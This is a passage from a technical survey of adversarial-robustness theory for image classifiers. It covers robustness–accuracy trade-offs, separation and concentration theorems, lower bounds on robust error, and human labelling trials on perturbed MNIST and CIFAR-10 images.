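No cleverer classifier escapes. After the attack, a +1 example whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like an unattacked −1 example whose strong feature has flipped. A classifier must give both the same label. The attacked examples with a correct strong feature make up 95% of cases, and the natural examples with a flipped one make up 5%, so each percentage point of clean accuracy that the classifier sacrifices on the flipped examples buys at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, if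 the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on both measures.

This does not contradict the separation theorem because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the artificial classes are not separated. A normal distribution has no outer limit, so any combination of weak features can occur with either label, and so can either value of the strong feature. Every possible input can therefore occur in either class, and the separation is zero. Without the flips, the strong feature alone would keep the classes 2 apart, and the theorem would guarantee a perfect classifier for any radius below 1.

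Yang and colleagues add that the conflict requires a radius of at least 2η, the distance between the class means. Overlap between the classes rules out a perfect classifier, but it does not by itself force a noticeable trade-off between robustness and accuracy. If η were 0.06 and the attacker could shift each feature by only 0.03, the sign of the average would still be right about 99.9% of the time, although the classes would overlap just as completely.

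The reply shows that the example is not a counterexample, but it does not show that photographs behave differently from the example. In the model, a robust classifier that relies on the strong feature has an error rate of 1 − p on unmodified inputs. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on such inputs after adversarial training. For the model to explain the trade-off, the robust features of the photographs would therefore have to point to the wrong label about one time in eight. That seems high for pictures that students had checked for a single clear subject.

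### Theorems that apply to every classifier

Other results seem to rule out robust classifiers for a much wider range of data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat an image with n values as a point in an n-dimensional cube. Their argument concerns any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The other labels then fill at least half, and in high dimensions a region that large comes close to nearly every point. Only a small part of the cube is farther than ε from it, and images of the class are safe only there. The chance that an image falls in this safe part is at most its volume times U, the highest probability density of the class, on a scale where evenly spread images have density 1. For ℓ2 changes, the share of the class that the classifier gets wrong or an attacker can fool is at least

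1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

The result depends heavily on U. At ε = 0.5, the standard ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10, the formula gives 1 − 0.066U. If a class consisted of static, with every value random and independent, U would be 1 and at least 93% of its images would be vulnerable or misclassified. But if just four of the 3,072 values were each limited to half their range, U would be 16 and the formula would give a negative number, which is no constraint. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to match, which restricts the images far more.

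The same formula applies to ℓ∞ changes, and at 8/255 its value is negative even for static. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer a sharper version for classes that occupy a small part of the cube. If ten classes filled the cube evenly, U would be 10, and the sharper version would guarantee that at least 13% of each class is vulnerable at 8/255. If U rose to 12, the guarantee would disappear.

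If images lie on a thin sheet inside the cube, the density is infinite and the bounds become vacuous. Shafahi and colleagues respond that one can thicken the sheet by adding random noise to every pixel and then attack the noisy images. But if the noise is small, the thickened sheet still fills only a tiny fraction of the cube, so U stays enormous.

Shafahi and colleagues also show that a large number of pixels is not by itself a problem. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels multiplies the ℓ2 change that can fool every classifier by b, but it also multiplies the ℓ2 length of the images by b. An enlarged MNIST with 3,136 values per image was much harder to attack than CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. They attribute this partly to a lower fundamental limit for CIFAR-10, whose images are more varied. But they compared trained networks, so the difference could also come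 from worse training. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the distance.

Fawzi and colleagues start from a generator that turns d normally distributed random numbers into an image. They assume that it is smooth, so a small change in the numbers causes only a small change in the image. If the image changes by at most L times as much as the numbers do, and no class covers more than half of the images, then for at least 83% of images a change of size 2L is enough to alter the label. In their scaling, the typical length of an image is about √d, so this change is relatively small when d is large and L is not.

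Such a generator cannot produce separated classes. If the random numbers that produce a cat picture are gradually changed into those that produce a dog picture, the picture changes gradually too. If every picture on the way counts as a cat or a dog, the label must switch somewhere between two nearly identical pictures. Fawzi and colleagues also allow generators whose output jumps, such as one with a separate function for each class. If the jump between classes is always at least 2r, their bound gives no information about smaller changes.

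They also prove that any labelling of the images the generator can produce can be extended to a classifier with a robustness guarantee. The classifier gives every other point the label of the nearest generated image. The change needed to alter a generated image's label is then at least half the distance to the nearest generated image with a different label. If the classes are 2r apart, that change is at least r, which is the guarantee in the separation theorem that Yang and colleagues proved two years later with the same construction.

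Even where the bound of Fawzi and colleagues applies, it still allows considerable robustness. Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, with d = 100, they estimated that for any classifier, a quarter of images are vulnerable to changes of at most a tenth of the typical image length. An image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so a tenth is about 2.8, more than five times the standard ℓ2 radius.

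### Concentrated data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, explain how the positive and negative theorems are compatible. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated.

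Their proof considers the region that a robust classifier assigns to a class. Images on which an attacker cannot fool the classifier must lie at least ε inside the region's edge. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its edge. If all images fit in a ball of radius 1, the part at least ε inside the edge has at most (1 − ε)^n times the region's volume, where n is the number of dimensions. With ε = 0.01 and n = 3,072, that is about 4 parts in 100 trillion, and nearly the whole class has to fit into that part.

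Concentration alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because all the classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on the distance between them. Suppose each class has a set containing all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. If both shares are zero, this is essentially the separation theorem. If δ is 1% and γ is 2%, a robust accuracy of 97% is possible. This version suits real data better, because a few ambiguous or mislabelled images reduce robust accuracy only slightly, whereas a single close pair of images from different classes violates r-separation.

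They also construct an example on a high-dimensional sphere where the bounds of Shafahi and colleagues don't apply. One class sits in a small cap of radius 0.1, and its density rises without limit towards the centre, which is why the bounds don't apply. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The two classes touch, but a flat cut between them is robust to small changes. If the classes are equally common, a change of 0.01 can cause about 10% of the images in the cap to be misclassified, but hardly any of the others, so the robust error is about 5%.

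The negative theorems therefore hold for spread-out data and the positive ones for concentrated, well-separated data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, the remaining question is whether real data have enough structure to avoid the negative results. Pixel images seem to meet the concentration condition easily, since photographs fill almost none of the cube of possible pixel values, but it is harder to establish that their classes are well separated.

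### When the classes meet at a boundary

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two classes with no gap between them. They assume that the data leave no part of the space empty and that the probability densities vary continuously. Both classes then occur near the optimal boundary, where they are equally likely, so even the most accurate classifier makes some mistakes. They ask how far the boundary has to move if one instead chooses the classifier with the highest robust accuracy at radius ε.

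They prove that within any bounded part of the space, requiring robustness moves the optimal boundary by at most a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth, and by at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. Corners matter because every image within ε of the boundary is vulnerable, so a robust classifier benefits from a shorter boundary. Cutting off the tip of a corner to a depth r reduces the error from vulnerable images by an amount proportional to εr, but adds error from mislabeled images proportional to r³. The two balance when r is proportional to √ε.

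Moving the boundary can reduce clean accuracy even less than the size of the movement suggests. Close to the optimal boundary, the two labels are almost equally likely, so choosing the less likely one adds little error. If a smooth boundary moves by about ε, clean accuracy falls by an amount of order ε². Robust accuracy can still be low, because many images may lie within ε of the boundary wherever it is.

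Tsipras and colleagues prove that robustness and accuracy conflict for every classifier on their artificial distribution, so a more flexible classifier cannot remove the conflict. Morris and colleagues contrast their own result with this theorem but describe it as a conflict among linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because the bounds of Morris and colleagues are informative only when ε is small compared with the scale on which the densities vary. The artificial distribution does not meet this condition, since its strong feature takes only two values, which leaves most of the space empty, and the attacker can move an input the full distance between the class means.

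For images, the constants matter as much as the powers of ε. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and a radius ε of 8/255, this is 0.999, while the new rate of √ε is 0.18, a large improvement. But in the smooth case the constant is proportional to d, and 3,072 times 8/255 is about 96, while no two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance. The bound therefore doesn't restrict the boundary unless the remaining factor is below about 0.01. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, which requires a number of examples that grows roughly as ε^(−2d) for smooth boundaries. With ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^20 examples.

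## Calculations of the lowest possible robust error

The smallest distance between differently labelled images in a dataset shows whether any of them are close enough to conflict, but not how many conflict or how much the conflicts reduce accuracy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a method for calculating the lowest robust error (one minus robust accuracy) that any classifier can reach on a given set of images from two classes.

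### Counting conflicts

Two images with different labels conflict if they are at most 2ε apart, because the balls of radius ε around them then overlap and a classifier can be robust on at most one of them. If a dataset contains ten conflicting pairs with no image in common, every classifier fails on at least ten images. The best bound comes from the largest set of such pairs, called a maximum matching.

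Suppose again that an image is a single number, and let ε be 0.1, so that images conflict at a distance of 0.2 or less. Each class has three images, and the table gives the distances between them.

| | B image at 0.35 | B image at 0.65 | B image at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A image at 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| A image at 0.50 | **0.15** | **0.15** | 0.35 |
| A image at 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 | **0.15** |

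Three pairs conflict, but two of them share the A image at 0.50, so the largest matching contains two pairs. Every classifier therefore fails on at least two of the six images, and robust accuracy cannot exceed 67%. A classifier that labels images below 0.2 as A and those above it as B reaches this limit. It fails on the A images at 0.50 and 1.00 and is robust on the other four.

A classical theorem about matchings shows that, with two classes, some classifier always reaches the limit. If each class has k images and the largest matching has M pairs, the lowest robust error is M/(2k). Optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, gives the same answer and also covers continuous distributions. Moving an A image onto a B image costs 0 if the two conflict and 1 otherwise, and the lowest error is (1 − average cost)/2. In the example, one of three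 moves costs 1, so the lowest error is (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3.

This limit applies only to robust accuracy. The classifier in the example could also answer A at exactly 0.50 and 1.00, which would give it 100% clean accuracy and leave its robust accuracy at 67%. A conflict forces a loss of clean accuracy only when the two images are at most ε apart, because a classifier that is robust on one must then mislabel the other. So even an unavoidable robust error would not necessarily explain why robust training lowers clean accuracy.

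### Two classes from each dataset

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (cats and horses in CIFAR-10), using 2,000 training images from each class. In ℓ∞ distance, the lowest possible error stays at zero until a radius of about 0.5 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 0.2 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is more than six times the usual radius of 8/255. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, so all pairs conflict and the lowest possible error is 50%.

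These zeros add little to the separation measurements, since a dataset whose closest pair is more than 2ε apart has no conflicts to count. They also depend on the sample, because the closest pair in the whole CIFAR-10 training set would conflict at a radius as small as 0.106 but is not among these 4 million pairs of cats and horses.

The ℓ2 results are more informative because conflicts appear gradually as the radius grows. Bhagoji and colleagues compared the lowest possible error with the error of adversarially trained networks on the same images. The networks' error was above the minimum, and the gap widened with the radius. Training stopped working altogether beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-10 needs a much larger radius than the other two before the lowest possible error reaches 50%. Training therefore failed at the smallest radius on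 the dataset with the most separation between its classes, which is hard to explain if a lack of separation limits the networks.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, three or more differently labelled images can conflict at once. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) handles this by giving each image a number q, the probability that a classifier labels it correctly under the worst allowed change. The classifier may randomize its answers. If the balls around several differently labelled images share a point, their q values add up to at most 1, because the probabilities of the answers at that point add up to 1. Finding the highest average q under these constraints is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

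For three equally common images from three different classes, the lowest error depends on how their balls overlap. If each pair of balls overlaps but no point lies in all three, each q can be 1/2 and the lowest error is 50%. If all three balls share a point, the q values average at most 1/3 and the lowest error is 67%.

The full calculation takes too much computation for ten classes, so Dai and colleagues calculate a lower bound by ignoring the larger groups and an upper bound by a different method. The two bounds are nearly equal at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3, they found about 3 million conflicting groups of three images and 10 million of four, but including these groups did not change the lower bound.

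A radius of 3 is six times the standard ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, so a typical image has no conflict until the radius exceeds 4. Most conflicts are between a few pairs of classes. In MNIST, these pairs are fours and nines, and sevens and nines, which look alike. In CIFAR-10, birds and deer conflict most, perhaps because their backgrounds are similar.

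Trained networks are far from these limits. Dai and colleagues cite the best certified networks, whose robustness is established by mathematical proof rather than by the failure of attacks. On CIFAR-10, these networks have a robust error of 60% at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and 80% at a radius of 2, while the lowest possible error on the training images is zero at both radii. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a network can be robust on an image even if no one can prove it, and because labelling new images is harder than labelling the training set.

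A fairer test compares the lowest possible error with a trained network's error on the same images. Dai and colleagues used TRADES to train a network on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. At a radius where the lowest possible error is close to zero, the network failed on about 60% of its training images, while guessing would fail on 67%. Larger networks helped only at the smallest radius tested. Removing the images that even the best possible classifier gets wrong did not help either. At a radius of 3, the error was 64% without those images in training and 57% with them, so they do not explain why training fails.

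### Other loss functions

Networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right label. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) calculated its lowest possible value for two classes. The classifier that minimises cross-entropy can differ from the one that makes the fewest errors. In the example above, the A image at 0.50 conflicts with two B images, and a classifier makes the fewest errors by misclassifying the A image. But giving A zero probability would make the cross-entropy infinite, so the best compromise gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3 wherever the balls overlap.

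They found that trained networks come closer to the lowest possible cross-entropy than to the lowest possible error. They attribute part of the gap in error, but not all of it, to the fact that training minimises cross-entropy rather than the error people report.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the calculation to many classes and a wide family of losses. Its image test is small, using 50 MNIST digits from each of four classes (1, 4, 7 and 9). In ℓ∞ distance, the minimum loss rises in steps as the radius grows, because the distances between digits cluster around a few values. When no balls around images of different classes overlap, a classifier can give the right label a probability of 1 throughout every ball, so the lowest possible cross-entropy is zero, as is the lowest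 possible error. Changing the loss therefore does not create a limit on robustness at the usual ℓ∞ radii, where the lowest possible error is zero.

### More images, more conflicts

All these calculations describe the collected images, just as the minimum distance does. Dai and colleagues directly checked how much this matters by calculating the lowest possible error for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 with different numbers of images.

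| ℓ2 radius | 1,000 training images per class | All training images (about 6,000 per class) | Test images (about 1,000 per class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 1.93% | 2.60% | 1.49% |
| 3.0 | 8.77% | 10.98% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 22.83% | 25.87% | 21.81% |

Using all the training images raises the calculated minimum robust error at every radius and more than doubles it at a radius of 2.0. This is expected, because the best classifier for a sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the whole distribution. The calculated minimum is therefore, on average, no higher than the true one, and it tends to rise as the sample grows.

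Even when CIFAR-10's labels are random, the calculated minimum robust error at 8/255 is also zero, although no classifier could do better than guessing on new images.

### A ceiling from estimated densities

Other calculations put the highest possible robust accuracy well below 100%. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives a limit of 67.49% on CIFAR-10, for an ℓ∞ radius of only 2/255. The calculation starts from the Bayes error, which is the error of the best possible classifier when there is no attacker. This error exceeds zero if the same image can occur with different labels.

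1. Estimate the probability density of each class by placing a smooth bump on every training image and adding the bumps up. This is called kernel density estimation.
2. Spread each density evenly over balls of radius ε, because robustness requires an image's label to hold throughout its ball.
3. Find the most probable class at every point, and mark the region close to where that class changes.
4. Count everything in the marked region as an error, and outside it count the chance that the most probable class is wrong.

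The method gives sensible results when the densities are known. On Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset, the upper limit on robust accuracy at a radius of 0.15 is 85.72%, and a network trained for certified robustness reaches 84.24%.

For CIFAR-10 the densities are unknown, and the ceiling comes from the bumps introduced in step 1. Applied to the training images alone, the remaining steps would give an error of zero, because they can produce an error only if differently labelled images lie within about 3ε (0.024 here) of each other, and the closest pair is 0.212 apart. The bumps fill the space between the images, and their width determines how much the classes overlap.

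In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues proved a formula for normal distributions that shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two images, each a single number, have different labels and are 1 apart, with a normal distribution centred on each.

| Standard deviation of each bump | Lowest error without an attacker | Lowest robust error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | below 0.001% | 0.003% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 5.5% |
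| 0.50 | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The calculated ceiling on robust accuracy for the same two images can be almost 100% or less than 80%, depending on the chosen width. Hardly any CIFAR-10 images are close enough together to show the actual density between them.

Overlapping densities can also produce a real trade-off between robustness and accuracy. For example, a dataset might have one strong feature with a mean of ±2, depending on the label, and 100 weak features with means of ±0.2, all with a standard deviation of 1. Without an attacker, the best classifier uses every feature and errs 0.2% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 can cancel the weak features, so the most robust classifier ignores them. Its error is 3.6% under attack and 2.3% on unmodified inputs, about ten times the first classifier's error on those inputs.

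The measured robust accuracy of existing networks exceeds the CIFAR-10 ceiling, which is supposed to hold for every classifier. Tsipras and colleagues measured 69.92% in 2018 at 2/255, the radius used for the ceiling, and the best network now reaches 75.28% at 8/255, a radius four times as large. These figures come from attacks, which can overestimate robust accuracy. But for the ceiling to hold, the attack on the newer network would have to have missed a harmful change on nearly 8% of all test images. Zhang and Sun also use a Bayes error of at least 3.1% for CIFAR-10, while the best ordinary network errs on only 0.5% of the test images. Their estimates evidently overstate how much the classes overlap.

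*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the approach to a weaker goal that allows a classifier to fail on a small share of the changes within the radius. The resulting limit is less restrictive because it corresponds to full robustness within a much smaller radius.

### Uncertain labels

Zhang and Sun reply directly to the argument from separation. They argue that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some pictures could show either of two things. They cite CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which many people relabelled the CIFAR-10 test images. More than a third of the images received more than one label.

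This figure overstates how many CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous, though some surely are. If 50 people label each image and each person makes a mistake 1% of the time, about 40% of images will get at least one wrong label even if every image is clear. Ambiguous images also lower clean and robust accuracy alike, so they could explain a gap between the two only if they lay within ε of clear ones.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, use the same labels but take account of how many people disagree. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

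1 − (share of people who chose the assigned label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 90% of people call a picture labelled "cat" a cat and 10% call it a dog, its label uncertainty is 0.2. The uncertainty is 1 if people split evenly and 2 if everyone considers the label wrong.

Zhang and Evans's ceiling on robust accuracy builds on earlier work about classifiers that get at least a fixed share of images wrong. An attacker succeeds on every image within ε of a misclassified one, so the lowest possible robust error depends on how small that enlarged region can be. Earlier calculations ignored the labels and produced ceilings far above what networks achieve. Zhang and Evans object that these calculations allow absurd classifiers. With two bell-shaped classes, for example, the enlarged region is smallest when the mistakes lie far out on one side, where any reasonable classifier would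 be right.

They therefore require the mistakes to fall on images whose average label uncertainty is high, about as high as for the mistakes of the best current networks. This leaves fewer possibilities, so the upper limit on robust accuracy cannot rise. For CIFAR-10, the limit falls well below the earlier estimates for perturbations of both 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

This does not contradict Yang and colleagues. A classifier that makes no mistakes has no error region to enlarge, and Zhang and Evans exclude such a classifier by assumption. Their ceiling is better read as a forecast for classifiers that make the same kinds of mistakes as current ones. That forecast is quite plausible, since they find that the best networks' mistakes concentrate on uncertain images. They suggest letting classifiers decline to answer on such images.

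### Data that could settle the disagreement

The matching method assumes that images nobody has collected have zero probability. Kernel density estimation assumes that probability spreads smoothly in all directions from every collected image. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right. For the same dataset, matching gives a ceiling of 100% on robust accuracy, while kernel density estimation gives 67%.

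More images from the same source would help, because researchers could measure how fast the lowest possible error rises as the sample grows. But at 8/255, even overlapping classes might produce no conflict until the sample reached millions or billions of images.

Labels for altered pictures would be cheaper to collect. CIFAR-10H covers only unmodified images, so it can't show whether ambiguous pictures lie within ε of clear ones. Researchers could start with clear photographs, search within that radius for the changes most likely to affect how people label them, and ask many people to label the results. Showing each person some pictures twice would help distinguish mistakes from real ambiguity. If the alterations almost never changed people's labels, the overlap in the density estimates would seem to come from the bumps used to build them. Frequent label changes would be harder to interpret,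 because the source of the images might never produce the altered pictures, but they would show that perturbations within the usual radius can change the label.

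## Experiments in which small changes alter the label people give

Researchers have run small trials of this kind on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The trials test whether the original label stays correct throughout the ball around an image, as both robust accuracy and the separation theorem of Yang and colleagues assume.

Separation only keeps images that the source can produce away from differently labelled ones. The ball around an image also contains an enormous number of images that the source never produces, and people may well give some of them another label. A classifier that keeps the original label on those images is robust by definition, but people would judge it wrong.

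### Pixel distance and meaning

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* and most later work concern networks that change their output when they should not. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes the opposite failure, in which altering an image changes the label people give it but not the network's output. It set no limit on the size of the alteration. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) then looked for such images within the norm balls in which classifiers were supposed to be robust.

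A classifier that first rounds every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 illustrates the problem. Nearly all pixels start close to one of these values, so changes smaller than about 0.5 rarely affect the rounded image, which makes the classifier very robust. But if an attacker draws new strokes at a brightness of 0.49, the rounding step deletes them even though people can see them clearly.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) attribute such label changes to a mismatch between distance and meaning. They call a distance aligned with people's labels if, for any image, all images with the same label are closer to it than any image with a different label. Pixel distances fail this test badly. In one of their examples, an ℓ2 change of about 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size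 is hard to notice.

Finding an aligned distance is as hard as classification. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define an aligned distance as 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels.

When the distance is misaligned with the labels people give, no single radius works well. Let the smallest perturbation that changes the label of an image x have size ε*(x). A radius below ε*(x) leaves out some larger changes that people would consider harmless, while a radius above it requires the classifier to ignore a real change of label.

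### The trial with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues drew 100 digits at random from the MNIST test set and used a program to try to turn each into a different digit within a given ℓ∞ radius.

1. Take training images with suitable other labels, such as sevens and fours if the original is a one.
2. Rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and shear and resize them, since people usually still read the same digit afterwards.
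3. Pick the version closest to the original digit.
4. Move each pixel of the original towards that version, by no more than the radius.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Neither method used a neural network, so the images do not depend on the weaknesses of any particular classifier.

At a radius of 0.4, ink can fade from 1 to 0.6 and blank paper can rise from 0 to 0.4. A stroke faded this much is therefore still brighter than one added to blank paper, though both are visible as grey.

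Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. Under the stated rule, a change succeeded if at least 70% of the people gave the image the same new label. The participants made almost no mistakes on unmodified digits, so careless labelling cannot explain the results. Everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| ℓ∞ radius | Label changed, automated images | Label changed, handmade images |
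|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A separate attack limited the number of altered pixels instead of the size of each alteration. It changed people's labels on 55% of the digits, typically by altering about 25 of the 784 pixels.

The 21% may be slightly too high. Jacobsen and colleagues report the same figure in an earlier version of the study, but they write that people agreed on a new label for only 14 of the 100 digits and on the old label for 74. The 21% probably includes every image whose most common answer changed, even if fewer than 70% of the people gave the new answer.

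However, both methods can miss perturbations that would change the label, so the table gives lower bounds on the share of digits that have one. The program evidently missed many at 0.4, where a person with an image editor succeeded more than twice as often.

### Provably robust and still wrong

Other researchers had trained an MNIST network and proved that it labels at least 87% of the test digits correctly under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that radius, the network's label matched the original label for 96% but matched the label people gave for only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, it matched the label people gave for 12%.

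These low figures come from the robustness requirement itself, not from a flaw in the proof or in that particular network. Perfect robust accuracy at 0.4 requires a classifier to always keep the original label. People changed their label on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so such a classifier would also agree with them on only 63% and 12%.

The classifier in the separation theorem has the same problem. The smallest distance between differently labelled MNIST training images is 0.737, which makes r about 0.37. If all possible MNIST digits are that well separated, the proof's classifier has perfect robust accuracy at a radius of 0.3. But at that radius, people give new labels to a fifth or a quarter of the altered digits. The theorem is still correct, but the classifier it guarantees at that radius is undesirable because it keeps the original labels on those digits.

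The objection is much weaker at the radius of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues use. At that radius, a new stroke can reach only a tenth of full brightness, and the 40 people did not label any digits with changes that small.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested several networks on the automated images that had changed people's labels. An ordinary network gave the new label to 33% of these images at radius 0.3 and 51% at radius 0.4, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 did so for 0% and 16%. There were only 21 such images at radius 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, but the pattern also held across a series of networks trained at different radii, with those trained at larger radii matching people's labels less often. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 matched them less often than the ordinary network did.

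### Why more digits might not help

Tramèr and colleagues doubt that a larger dataset would correct such errors by including digits that resemble the altered ones. MNIST's creators centred and straightened the digits and left almost no grey in them, so even an infinitely large MNIST might contain no digit with half-erased strokes. The classes would then stay separated however many digits people collected, and nobody could detect the problem from ordinary test accuracy. One of their networks, trained at a radius of 0.4, had 90% robust accuracy at that radius.

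Such a network can do well on new digits only if the data contain features that predict the label and survive large changes, but that people do not use to define the class. Tramèr and colleagues call these features "overly-robust". For example, an eight uses a lot of ink, so the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to eights in MNIST, and it survives changes of 0.4. It is probably a poor clue in handwriting generally, because people use pens of different widths.

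They make the idea precise with an artificial dataset. A hidden number z is +1 or −1. People label an input by the sign of a first feature, which equals z/2. A second feature equals z with probability

(1 + 1/k) / 2

and −z otherwise. In the wider world k is large. With k = 100, the second feature matches people's label only 50.5% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues assume that the makers of a dataset remove unusual inputs, which lowers k to just above 1. With k = 1.02, the second feature matches 99% of the time.

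A classifier that uses only the second feature then has 99% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99, because a change of that size cannot move the feature from +1 past zero. But a change of just over 0.5 reverses the sign of the first feature, which changes the label people give. At a radius of 0.99, an attacker can therefore make this classifier disagree with people on every input.

The example also shows how separation can mislead. If the inputs were selected so that the second feature always matched, the two classes would be 2 apart entirely because of a feature that people ignore, and the separation theorem would still guarantee a perfect classifier at any radius below 1.

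Researchers who know which features should not matter can vary them during training. Tramèr and colleagues did this on MNIST by letting the attacker rotate and shift each digit before changing its pixels. This made high robust accuracy harder to reach at large radii, as expected if the labels there are wrong, and the networks agreed with people more often. Those trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

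### The trial with small photographs

The CIFAR-10 trial matters more to the wider dispute than the MNIST one, because MNIST is an unusual dataset and a radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual radius for photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, so their attack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an AI model that accepts images, labelled these altered images and rated their confidence in each label as low or high. The three people also labelled the unmodified versions.

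The people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly on average, or roughly 1,675 of them. The researchers assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 altered images right. This gives an estimated human accuracy of

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%,

which is close to the limit that they separately forecast for trained networks.

The attack accounts for only part of the human error, about 6 of the 9.5 percentage points by a rough calculation. The network failed on these images, so they were probably harder than average to begin with, and people misread some of the unmodified versions too. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the unmodified ones.

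Bartoldson and colleagues also sorted the altered images by whether they still showed the right object. They accepted an image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, for example because the attack had added features of a bird or a deer. The others showed no clear object.

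This is a small study, and all three people belonged to the team and knew the pictures had been altered. Some of the 727 images may have been ambiguous from the start, which would make 7% too high. The figure could also be too low, because the attack was designed to fool a network, and one designed to fool people might change their label on more images. It also assumes that people would misread none of the other 7,371 images, when they would surely misread a few.

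By contrast, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, had judged by eye that changes of the same size, 8/255, were imperceptible on CIFAR-10. They thought some pictures looked partly like another class at 16/255, and many had changed class altogether at 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a trial by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

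Both views of 8/255 may be fair, because the result of an attack depends on the network it targets. Addepalli and colleagues note that attacks on robust networks tend to produce features of the wrong class, while attacks on ordinary networks look more like noise. If so, label-changing perturbations will make up a growing share of the remaining failures as networks improve.

### Later trials

Later work adds little evidence about changes this small. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two photographs altered by at most 8/255 and a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience called the house a road and the sea a mountain, the same labels the network gave. This confirms that changes this small can alter the label people give, but two selected pictures and a short list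 of answers cannot show how common such images are.

Two studies concern larger differences. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes large, visible changes that make a picture unrecognisable to people while networks still label it correctly. Its pilot trial had only five participants. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two labels for each. Each of the four networks predicted a person's choice about half the time, no better than guessing, while the majority answer of other people predicted it at least 85% of the time.

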